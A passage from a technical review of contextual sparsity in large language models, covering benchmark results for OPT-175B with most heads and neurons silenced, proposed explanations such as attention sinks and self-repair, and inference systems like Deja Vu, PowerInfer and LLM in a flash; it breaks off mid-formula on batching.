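| COPA (choose a cause or effect) | 86.0 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| LAMBADA (give the last word of a passage) | 75.8 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
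| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 44.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 60.3 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Winogrande (what does a word refer to?) | 72.6 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| CB (does a text support a claim, contradict it or neither?) | 35.2 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

Perplexity hardly changed either. On WikiText it was 10.82 for the full model, 10.80 with the neurons silenced and 10.87 with the heads silenced. OPT-66B gave similar results at 50% sparsity, with accuracy going from 79.2% to 79.3% on PIQA and from 60.3% to 58.8% on RTE.

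With both heads and neurons silenced, the average over the seven tasks rises from 65.0% to 65.4%. The whole increase comes from CB, and without it the average falls by about half a point, a small loss for skipping three quarters of the model. CB is a poor test of damage because it has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. The model scores 35% before anything is silenced, which leaves almost no room for its score to fall.

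Results from Shrestha and colleagues show how this can hide an effect. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, OPT-66B went from 26.3% to 26.4% when they silenced 70% of its heads and many of its neurons. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, fell from 52.1% to 47.3% when they silenced only half of its heads, though its scores on easier tasks such as PIQA hardly changed. OPT-66B did slightly worse on the other eight of their nine tasks, and its average fell from 57.0% to 56.0%.

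Liu and colleagues also combined the 75% sparsity with 4-bit quantization of the weights. The average over their seven tasks was 65.1%, compared with 64.2% for quantization alone. They concluded that the two kinds of error do not compound. Skipping most of a quantized model is unlikely to improve it, so the 0.9-point difference probably reflects the limited precision of the benchmarks.

### What the test did not cover

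All the OPT models in the test use ReLU. The only other model was BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022 that uses GELU. Liu and colleagues silenced 50% of its heads but only 30% of its neurons, or about 37% of the model by the same weighting. PIQA fell from 79.0% to 78.7% and RTE from 61.7% to 60.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower share of silenced neurons to the activation function. That is plausible because GELU produces hardly any exact zeros, but OPT and BLOOM also differ in their training data, and testing BLOOM at a single setting does not establish how sparse it could be. Newer models that lack exact zeros can still lose many activations. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 can lose generally grows with model size.

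The tasks also required the model to generate very little text. Multiple-choice questions and perplexity require none, and LAMBADA requires one word. In these tasks the model reads text written by someone else, but when it generates a long answer it also reads its own earlier output, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Liu and colleagues timed how fast the sparse model generated text but did not score that text.

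A short answer can also stay the same when the rest of the model's prediction changes. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They divided each model's computation into separate contributions, such as the vector that one head moves from one token to another. For a text of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million such contributions. They then kept only the contributions that were large relative to the others arriving at the same point and set the rest to zero.

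About 0.1% of the contributions were enough to recover the model's most likely next token. With 1%, the reduced model recovered the tokens that make up the top 40 to 60% of the probability, and recovering more took roughly ten times as many contributions. These percentages can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, because Kervadec and colleagues split heads by token and treated the output of a whole MLP block as one contribution. But the results show that a model's most likely token can stay the same while much of its distribution changes. The stable perplexities of OPT-175B are some evidence against such a change in that model, but perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

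Finally, Liu and colleagues did not separate inputs by whether the model had learned the answer. An average sparsity of 95% could hide a difference between questions about familiar subjects and questions on which the model was guessing. Kervadec and colleagues found that the amount of computation a prediction needs varies with the input, and in similar ways across models. It was lower when the predicted token was a common one and higher when the model's probabilities were more spread out. The second correlation was weak, averaging 0.22, and spread-out probabilities don't necessarily mean that the model lacks information, since many words could follow "She bought a new" however much the model has learned.

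## Why the output barely moves: explanations since 2023

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model can lose most of its heads and neurons at a token and still make nearly the same prediction. Some concern the heads and neurons themselves, many of which add very little. Others concern how later layers and the final choice of token reduce the effect of the missing parts. Several of these reasons can hold at once. Researchers have tested some of them by changing a model and measuring the result, but for others they have only observed a pattern that fits.

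### A few large contributions

A block's output is a sum of one vector per unit, so dropping most of the terms changes the output little if a few of them are much longer than the rest. The size of the change depends on how quickly the lengths fall off from longest to shortest. An example is an MLP block of OPT-175B that keeps only the 5% of its 49,152 neurons with the longest contributions. If all contributions are assumed, for simplicity, to be at right angles to one another, the squared length of their sum equals the sum of their squared lengths.

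| Length of the i-th longest contribution | Relative error after dropping 95% of the neurons |
|---|---|
| The same for all neurons | 97% |
| Proportional to 1/√i | 51% |
| Proportional to 1/i | 1.5% |

Both uneven distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning a few values are far larger than the typical one, but the small contributions can be dropped only in the steeper distribution.

The two-pass test by Liu and colleagues is a causal test of this explanation because it removes units from the model. Removing units with small outputs did far less harm than removing neurons at random. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a similar imbalance across whole models. The importance of heads and other components is extremely heavy-tailed, and a given head strongly affects the correct token's score at only a small share of tokens.

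The origin of the imbalance is less clear. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* and later work on training dynamics offer reasons why most ReLU neurons become inactive, but those theories do not cover attention heads. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) compares models with and without residual connections and finds that these connections make activations more heavy-tailed during training. That result concerns activations in general, so it does not show that the contributions of individual heads and neurons are also heavy-tailed.

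### The stream is much longer than what a block adds

A second explanation concerns the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. Liu and colleagues compared the stream at consecutive layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In OPT-175B, the similarity was about 0.99 from the second layer on, and the first layer changed the stream most. They also found that a block's output vector is much shorter than the stream vector and nearly at right angles to it.

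These two facts determine how long the output is. If x is the stream and f is the output added to it, and the two are at right angles, then

cos(x, x + f) = ‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + ‖f‖²)

A cosine of 0.99 gives ‖f‖ ≈ 0.14 ‖x‖. If silencing removes 10% of the energy (squared length) of f, the missing part has length √0.1 ‖f‖, or about 32% of the block's output. This equals √0.1 × 0.14 ‖x‖, which is only about 4.5% of the vector that the next block receives.

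Each of the model's 96 layers adds a new error. If the errors are independent, their squared lengths add up, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. The calculation has 96 steps because the 0.99 figure applies to whole layers, each of which contains an attention block and an MLP block. Applying the same figure to each of the 192 blocks gives a higher estimate.

| Assumption | Total error relative to the final stream |
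|---|---|
| 96 layers, each with cosine 0.99; stream keeps the same length | 0.44 |
| 192 blocks, each with cosine 0.99; stream keeps the same length | 0.62 |
| 96 layers, each with cosine 0.99; stream lengthens as outputs accumulate | 0.29 |

The last row is the most consistent with outputs at right angles to the stream, because adding such outputs must lengthen the stream, here by a factor of about 2.6. Early errors then shrink relative to the stream, but the final error is still several times the error from one layer. If all the errors pointed the same way and the stream kept its length, their sum would be more than four times as long as the stream.

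Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the direction of such an error determines whether it matters. They changed the order of computation in OPT-175B so that several blocks read the same input, and in separate tests they skipped whole layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the model | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Attention and MLP blocks of a layer read the same input | 77.4 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
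| All blocks of two consecutive layers read the same input | 25.2 | 0 | 50.9 |
| A quarter of the layers skipped | 71.1 | 63.9 | 78.4 |
| Half of the layers skipped | 44.1 | 2.4 | 68.8 |

When two layers read the same input, the second lacks the output of the first. By the calculation above, that output is only about 14% as long as the stream, yet without it the model did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and PIQA. Skipping a quarter of the layers lowered the LAMBADA score by almost 12 points, while silencing about 75% of the heads and neurons across all layers lowered it by half a point. A block's output is therefore short but often essential, so the length of the stream cannot by itself explain why silencing most of the block does so little harm. The errors from silencing must shrink, cancel one another or point in directions that the rest of the model hardly uses.

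A high cosine can also hide large changes. If a few entries make up most of a vector's length, its cosine with the next layer's vector stays near 1 even when all the other entries change. *PhaseQuant* (2026) describes large updates in a model's early layers, where a few entries of the stream become extremely large, followed by small updates in the middle layers.

The explanation also risks being circular. Liu and colleagues suggest that a block's output is small because most of its units contribute little, which makes the small updates a result of sparsity as well as a reason it does no harm. They support this with proofs that bound the size of a block's output, but the proofs assume random weights and so reveal little about the effects of training.

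### Heads that average over everything

To explain the sparsity in attention, Liu and colleagues plotted the attention weights of three heads from one layer for a sentence about a shipping company's vehicles, where the next word should be "truck". Two heads gave high weights to particular words, such as "shipping" and "like", while the third spread its weights fairly evenly. Dropping heads like the third did not affect the prediction, and they report that heads with even weights are largely the same ones whose output vectors have small norms.

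Averaging alone can shorten a head's output. The average of n vectors of equal length and unrelated directions is about 1/√n times as long as each of them, so a head that averages evenly over 100 such vectors produces an output about a tenth as long as that of a head that picks out one. In real models the vectors share a component, which averaging preserves.

Liu and colleagues also propose a reason why only some heads pick out particular tokens. They compare attention to mean-shift clustering, an algorithm that groups points by repeatedly moving each one to a weighted average of its neighbours. For a current token y and context tokens xⱼ, a head computes the average

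m(y) = Σⱼ K(xⱼ, y) xⱼ / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, y)

where K(xⱼ, y) is the exponential of a similarity score that depends on the head's weights. Mean-shift replaces y with m(y) and repeats. Attention multiplies m(y) by another matrix and adds the result to y, which pulls similar tokens together from layer to layer. Each head measures similarity differently, so a token may have close neighbours according to one head and none according to another.

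The mean-shift explanation remains a hypothesis. An attention head matches mean-shift only if one of its trained matrices is replaced with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The explanation fits the attention maps but does not predict how many heads will be idle, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether preventing the clustering removes the sparsity.

### Attention sinks and dormant heads

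A head can also have a short output when its attention is very concentrated. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that in these heads, the sink's value vector (the vector the head takes from that token) is much shorter than those of other tokens. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the sink therefore adds almost nothing to the stream. Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it does this and active when it contributes significantly.

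One attention head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B put its weight on the first token in Wikipedia text but attended to other tokens in computer code from GitHub. Zeroing the head made the model's predictions much worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. This shows that the importance of this head depends on the context, so static pruning based on Wikipedia text could wrongly remove it.

To see how sinks develop, Guo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of characters, three of which served as triggers. After a trigger, the correct next character was a copy of the one before the trigger; otherwise, it depended only on the current character. The attention head learned to copy at triggers and to attend to the first token everywhere else. As the first token received more weight during training, its value vector shrank, which in turn led the head to give it even more weight.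 Guo and colleagues observed the same rising weights and shrinking vectors during the training of OLMo 7B, an open language model.

The underlying constraint is that softmax, the function that computes attention weights, makes them add up to one. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studies a simple task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero elsewhere. The paper proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves this task with almost no error must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. The other tokens need informative value vectors for use at the trigger, so giving them weight elsewhere would make the output nonzero. A model with several layers needs such a sink in at least one layer and position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one,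 can solve the task without a sink.

Changes to larger models support this account. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues gave each head in a 15-billion-parameter model a gate that could reduce the head's output directly, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Sinks are nevertheless an unreliable guide to which heads a model can do without. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways to identify idle heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as idle, then measured accuracy on MMLU. Using the best of their own scores for each model, they could zero 12.2% of the heads on average and stay within 1% of the original accuracy,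 compared with only 4.6% when the score was the weight on the first token. The length of a head's output relative to those of other heads in its layer was the best score in 8 of the 14 models.

The 12.2% is far below the 50 to 80% of heads that Liu and colleagues silenced in OPT-175B. Part of the gap may come from differences between the studies, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a harder benchmark, silenced the same heads throughout each prompt and studied models with at most 14 billion parameters. But if 12.2% is typical, fully dormant heads are only a small part of the heads that larger models can lose, and most of the other heads that Liu and colleagues silenced must have contributed something.

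Some sinks also do useful work. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two groups of sinks in vision transformers, one with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length and another with vectors of normal length. Heads that attend to the second group add nearly the same vector to every position, so Fesser and colleagues call these "broadcast sinks". Zeroing a sink's value vector made little difference in the first group but clearly changed the final representations in the second. Language models may not have the same two groups in similar proportions, since these vision models, unlike most language models, let every position attend to every other. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that punctuation and other tokens can also absorb attention in language models, and recommends looking for high attention weights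 and short value vectors together.

### Later layers that compensate

The explanations so far concern units that contribute little. But a unit could also contribute a lot, with later layers making up for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

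McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because a missing output should also harm the later layers that use it.

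The later layers responded in two ways. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the top token's score. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was gone. At the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and that others had suggested as the source of such backups.

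Rushing and Nanda extended the experiment from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For some heads, self-repair sometimes exceeded the direct effect lost.

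A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, one neuron in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons involved varied with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

These experiments test self-repair causally, but they do not establish how much it contributes to contextual sparsity. Both studies focused on parts with large effects and removed one at a time, while contextual sparsity removes many parts with small outputs. The two-pass test also prevents one form of repair, because a backup head with a small output in the first pass is silenced in the second and cannot compensate. The outputs of the remaining units can still change in response. A trained predictor that takes the altered stream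 as input could select a backup head, so repair may contribute more in systems that predict which units to keep.

Whether a unit is idle or other units compensate for its loss matters when researchers remove several units together. Suppose that removing either head A or head B alone leaves the correct token's score unchanged. Head A contributed nothing, while head B added 0.5, which head C supplies when B is removed. Removing A and C together leaves the score unchanged, but removing B and C together lowers it by 0.5. This would fit the finding in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that many heads can be removed individually but far fewer can be removed together.

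Measuring the direct effect before removal would reveal head B, but a small direct effect is not enough to show that a unit is idle. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect but large total effects, because later layers use their outputs. An output close to zero is stronger evidence that a unit is idle, since it gives later layers almost nothing to use.

Why models repair themselves is uncertain, and none of the following proposals has yet had a decisive test. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally damages parts of a network, which would favour backups. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer tends to correct the current prediction, so that a later head completes a task if an earlier one has not. They also note that some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired. *The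 Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that residual connections let training build many short computational paths that depend only weakly on one another.

### Zeroing a head or replacing its output

Whether a unit counts as unneeded also depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, as silencing does. Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated text. Both self-repair studies mainly used resample ablation.

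Suppose a head's output is always close to (5, 0), varying by about 0.1 from one text to another. Zero ablation causes an error of about 5 and makes the head look important. Mean ablation causes an error of only about 0.1, because the head's output barely depends on the text. The model needs the constant vector, but it could store that vector instead of recomputing it for each token.

Broadcast sinks behave much like this. Fesser and colleagues found that removing such a sink's contribution had a substantial effect. Replacing its value vector with another sink's had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's. In *Learn from the Past*, Yao and Wang (2025) found that when a head in Llama 3.1 8B put most of its weight on the sink, its output was close to the sink's value vector. Including the average of the other value vectors made the approximation closer. The same head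 could move in and out of this state as the model generated text.

Zero ablation can also disturb a model in ways largely unrelated to the information a head carries. Rushing and Nanda advise against it for studying what a head does, because it changes the length of the residual stream the most. For inference, a model that tolerates zeros may tolerate even higher sparsity when stored averages replace the silenced outputs, at least where those outputs have a large constant part.

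### Errors that shrink, cancel or go unused

Normalisation accounts for some of the apparent repair. Before the final scores, and before each block in most models, the model divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains grows slightly. For a head whose output affects nothing else, Rushing and Nanda derive

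change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct token's score is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. To isolate this effect, they held every later head and MLP block fixed and let only the normalisation factor change.

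This kind of repair multiplies the scores of all tokens by the same factor, so it can make the model more confident but cannot change which token ranks first. It also cannot restore information that only the removed head supplied.

Other experiments suggest that the layers themselves reduce errors. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changes the residual stream after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changes over wide regions and then changes quickly at a boundary. Untrained models have no such regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) disturbs the stream at an early layer and finds that the effect near the end depends on the direction of the disturbance. Earlier work had shown that small disturbances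 have less effect when more layers lie between them and the measurement.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and tracked it through the later layers. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned towards 1, which could happen just because the stream grows. But the remaining amount of the added vector also decayed exponentially, which the stream's growth cannot explain.

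If each layer modestly reduced the error it inherits, the total error would be well below the earlier estimate of 0.44. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the error each block introduces from the error it inherits, and defines a gain that is below 1 when the block reduces the relative energy of the inherited error. If every layer added an error of 0.045 and had a gain of 0.9, the total would level off at about 0.14. With a gain of 0.5, it would stay near 0.06.

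Errors can also partly cancel. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) finds a strong negative interaction between the errors from rounding weights in different blocks. Theory alone does not guarantee that errors shrink or cancel. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives a worst-case limit in which every later block amplifies an early error. With 5% amplification per layer, an error at the first layer of a 96-layer model could grow about a hundredfold. Real models evidently stay far from that limit, but this evidence comes from rounded weights and added vectors. Silencing removes the smallest contributions, and its errors may shrink or cancel to a different degree.

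Errors that persist may still have little effect on the prediction. The stream of OPT-175B has 12,288 entries, so if an error has 0.44 of the stream's length and a random direction, its component along any one fixed direction, such as the direction that separates the scores of two tokens, is only about 0.44/√12,288 ≈ 0.004 of the stream's length. The length of an error is therefore a poor measure of its effect. However, errors from silencing are not random, and the experiment in which two layers receive the same input shows how much damage a short but important missing vector can do.

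Finally, choosing the top token hides any error too small to change which token ranks first. This helps explain why answers on multiple-choice tests stay stable, but not why OPT-175B's perplexity hardly changed.

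## Turning skipped units into faster inference, 2023 to 2026

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the processor reads every weight from memory and uses it in a single multiplication. Liu and colleagues calculated how long this takes for OPT-175B on eight NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPUs.

| Task | Weights read | Computing time | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a 128-token prompt in one pass | 330 GB | 18 ms | 21 ms |
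| Generating 128 tokens one by one | 41,000 GB | 18 ms | 2,600 ms |

Processing a 128-token prompt and generating 128 tokens require the same amount of arithmetic. With a prompt, the processor reads each weight once and applies it to all 128 tokens. During generation, it reads the whole model again for every token, so reading takes about 145 times as long as computing. Not reading a neuron's weights therefore saves nearly all the time that neuron would have taken.

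Liu and colleagues measured 40 ms per generated token, of which the MLP blocks took 19 ms, the attention blocks 13 ms, communication between the GPUs 6 ms and everything else 2 ms. Running only 15% of the neurons and half of the heads, the shares that their predictors allowed, would ideally cut the combined MLP and attention time from 32 ms to about 9 ms. The other 8 ms would not change, so a token would take about 17 ms, which is 2.3 times faster. This estimate assumes that choosing the units takes no time.

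### How Deja Vu chooses and skips units

Liu and colleagues' system, Deja Vu, has to identify which units matter before it reads their weights. Liu and colleagues first considered finding the important neurons by searching for the largest products kᵢ · x, as Li and colleagues had suggested. But in OPT-175B, each search took more than 10 ms with HNSW and more than 4 ms with FAISS, another search program, while computing the whole MLP block takes only 0.2 ms.

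Liu and colleagues replaced the search with a small two-layer network for each block, which takes the input vector and produces one score per neuron. To train it, they ran the full model on ordinary text and labelled each neuron at each token as positive if its activation reached a threshold and negative otherwise. The predictors for attention work the same way, with one score per head. With a hidden layer of 1,024 units, a predictor for one MLP block of OPT-175B has about 63 million weights, or 5% of the block's 1.2 billion. That is a noticeable addition when the model reads only 15% of the block's weights.

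Deja Vu predicts which units to skip ahead of time, because running a predictor just before each block could cancel the time saved. While an attention block runs, a predictor uses that block's input to choose neurons for the MLP block that follows. Another predictor chooses attention heads for the next layer while the MLP block runs. The slightly outdated input usually works well enough because the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer.

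Liu and colleagues also prove that a search with the older input finds nearly the best matches if the two inputs are close enough. The theorem guarantees little at the similarity they measured. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 0.14 apart, so a neuron's inner product with the input could change by up to 0.14, whereas unrelated vectors of length 1 with 12,288 entries typically have an inner product of only about 0.01. The finished system's task scores are better evidence that predicting ahead works.

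Skipping an attention head also leaves gaps in the KV cache. To attend to earlier tokens, a head needs a key vector and a value vector for each of them, which the model normally computes once and stores in this cache. If the model skips a head at token 10 and selects it at token 20, the head's key and value for token 10 are missing. Deja Vu therefore saves the input vector whenever it skips a head, and computes the missing keys and values from the saved vectors when it next selects that head. This adds little delay because the model has to read the head's weights at token 20 anyway, and the extra arithmetic takes almost no time.

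The last component is the kernels, the programs that run on the GPU. A standard library first copies the selected weights into a new matrix and then multiplies by it. Reading the weights, writing the copy and reading the copy triples the memory traffic, so with a quarter of the weights selected, the traffic would still be 75% of the full model's. Deja Vu uses a fused kernel that multiplies the selected weights as it reads them, which made the operation up to 4 times faster than the standard PyTorch version.

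Speed also depends on how the weights are laid out in memory. NVIDIA GPUs usually fetch memory in blocks of 128 bytes, enough for 64 weights of 16 bits each. If a neuron's output weights were scattered, each fetch could bring in one useful weight and 63 useless ones. Deja Vu therefore stores each neuron's output weights next to one another. FMInference's documentation also recommends keeping a multiple of 128 neurons.

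At about 75% sparsity, Deja Vu generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, NVIDIA's optimised library, and 4.8 to 6 times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face implementation. Liu and colleagues measured this with one sequence at a time (a batch size of 1) and prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. The comparison with FasterTransformer is more informative, because much of the speedup over Hugging Face came from that code being slow even without sparsity. The speedup over FasterTransformer was not far below the ideal 2.3, so prediction and irregular memory access removed only part of the gain.

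### Cheaper predictors

Prediction can cost more than it saves in a smaller model. Akhauri and colleagues timed OPT-13B with half of its heads and neurons silenced.

| Version of OPT-13B | Latency |
|---|---|
| Full model | 2,609 ms |
| Same half removed for every input | 2,014 ms |
| Predictors throughout the model, as in Deja Vu | 2,981 ms |
| One predictor for the whole model (ShadowLLM) | 2,562 ms |

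Removing a fixed half of the model cut inference time by 23%. Using Deja Vu-style predictors to choose what to skip made the model 14% slower than skipping nothing. Such predictors perform only about 2% of the arithmetic in OPT-1.3B, but each one requires the GPU to start extra kernels and read extra weights.

ShadowLLM uses a single predictor that takes the output of the first attention block and ranks the heads and neurons of all later layers at once. The system can therefore silence more units in some layers than in others, which generally gave lower perplexity than silencing the same share in every layer. ShadowLLM was up to 20% faster than Akhauri and colleagues' own implementation of Deja Vu's method, but in the table above it is only 2% faster than the full model. Its main advantage is higher accuracy, which comes from its gradient-based ranking.

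Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026), in *SVDP*, build predictors from the model's own weights, without training. Their method is for gated MLPs whose gate uses ReLU, where neuron i contributes

ReLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

This is exactly zero whenever gᵢ · x is zero or negative, so the predictor only has to guess the sign of gᵢ · x. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the gate weights gᵢ. Serbin and colleagues approximate G by the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B, using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the best approximation of a given size. The predictor marks neuron i as active if

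(ABx)ᵢ + bᵢ > 0

They fit A and B to be most accurate on typical inputs, taken from a small calibration text. The offset bᵢ is needed because the approximation shifts the scores, and a cut-off at zero would silence many active neurons. To set the offsets, an algorithm starts with cut-offs that lose almost nothing. It then repeatedly raises the cut-off whose increase adds the least error, until it reaches the desired sparsity. The error counts a neuron's whole contribution, including the length of vᵢ.

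The model then computes gᵢ · x for the neurons marked as active and drops those that turn out to be zero or negative before reading their uᵢ and vᵢ. This second check lets the predictor be small and cautious. In a version of Llama 2 7B, the input has d = 4,096 entries and each block has D = 11,008 neurons. Suppose that A and B have an inner dimension of r = 256, the predictor rules out half of the neurons, and the second check raises the inactive share to 90%. The number of multiplications per block is then

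r(d + D) + 0.5dD + 2 × 0.1dD ≈ 35 million

compared with 3dD ≈ 135 million for the full block, a reduction by a factor of 3.8.

The gain in generation speed was smaller, partly because SVDP leaves attention unchanged. Serbin and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters that other researchers had adapted to use ReLU. On a consumer GPU, the models generated text up to 1.8 times faster, and their average benchmark scores fell by less than one point. Building the predictors took about 10 minutes and 20,000 tokens of text, while training Deja Vu's predictors for the same kind of model took about three hours.

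They also compared several predictors in the adapted Llama 2 7B, running all of them without overlapping prediction with computation. The test therefore does not compare the complete systems.

| Predictor | Average score on eight benchmarks | Programming score (HumanEval) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 38.9 | 17.7 | 1.00 |
| SVDP, r = 256 | 38.8 | 17.7 | 1.64 |
| PowerInfer | 37.9 | 15.9 | 1.63 |
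| Polar Sparsity | 35.5 | 6.1 | 1.64 |
| Deja Vu | 33.4 | 2.4 | 1.64 |

The choice of calibration text explains little of SVDP's advantage over the Deja Vu and Polar Sparsity predictors. Serbin and colleagues calibrated SVDP on mathematics and code but trained the other predictors on web and Wikipedia text, which could have favored SVDP. When they calibrated SVDP on Chinese exam questions instead, its average on the other seven benchmarks fell only from 39.8 to 39.1, and its programming score was still 15.9.

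SVDP works much less well without ReLU. In an ordinary Qwen2-7B, which uses SiLU, silencing just 25% of the neurons lowered the average score from 63.9 to 60.3.

### Models that do not fit in memory

The largest speedups occur on computers whose GPU memory cannot hold the whole model. These computers often run some layers on the GPU and the rest on the slower CPU. A GPU with 24 GB of memory can hold only 37% of a 30-billion-parameter model, and the CPU then accounts for 98% of the computing time.

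In *PowerInfer*, Song, Mi and colleagues (2023) split the model between the GPU and CPU by neuron instead of by layer. They recorded activations in OPT-30B on about a million tokens of Wikipedia and found that 26% of the neurons in an MLP block produced 80% of the activations. PowerInfer keeps these frequently used "hot" neurons on the GPU and the rest on the CPU. For each token, predictors estimate which neurons will be active, and each processor computes the active ones it holds. The system then only has to add the two partial results, because an MLP block's output is a sum over neurons.

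The hot neurons were largely the same across kinds of text. Of the 20% of neurons that were active most often, more than 90% were the same in tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, so a placement based on Wikipedia text should also suit other uses.

On a PC with an RTX 4090 GPU, PowerInfer was on average 7.2 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Its largest speedup was 11.69 times, with a version of Falcon-40B that uses ReLU. Song and colleagues added PowerInfer's components one at a time to see where this gain came from. Skipping inactive neurons made llama.cpp 3.3 times as fast. Splitting each layer's neurons at random between the CPU and GPU, so that both worked on it, raised the speedup to 7.8 times, and placing the hot neurons on the GPU raised it to 11.69. Skipping neurons alone therefore gave less than a third of the final speedup.

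PowerInfer's average speedup fell to 2.9 times when the weights were stored in 4 bits, which lets more of the model fit on the GPU. For two models with SwiGLU, the speedup was only 1.5 and 1.7 times.

In *LLM in a flash*, Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023) consider devices whose main memory is also too small to hold the model. They keep the weights in flash storage, the slower memory that holds files on phones and laptops, and load neurons as needed. Attention weights, about a third of the model, stay in main memory. The table shows the time to load the weights for one token of OPT-6.7B when half of the model fits in memory.

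| Method | Data read from flash | Reading speed | Loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole model | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half of the model in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Load only the neurons predicted to be active | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Also keep neurons used for recent tokens | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Also store each neuron's weights together | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

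Prediction reduced the data loaded by 87% but the loading time by only 32%, because flash storage is slow at reading many small pieces. Keeping the neurons used for the last five tokens in memory helped because nearby tokens share many of them. Storing each neuron's input and output weights side by side doubled the size of each piece. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried storing neurons that fire together next to each other. This failed because many neurons fired most often with the same highly active ones, so the system loaded those repeatedly.

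Including computation, the time per token on a GPU fell from 2,218 to 84 ms, a factor of 26, but the baseline reloads the entire model for every token. A fairer baseline keeps half of the weights in memory. Compared with that, the speedup was 2.8 times for a ReLU version of Falcon 7B on a CPU. Alizadeh and colleagues also report that their method used more total energy than a dense model of similar size because generation took longer.

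### The batching problem

All these speedups are for one sequence at a time. A server usually generates text for many users in one batch, so it can read each weight once and apply it to every sequence. It can then skip reading a neuron's weights only if no sequence in the batch needs them. The share of neurons that no sequence needs is called the union sparsity.

If each of B sequences independently used a share p of the neurons, the batch as a whole would use

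1 − (1 − p)ᴮ

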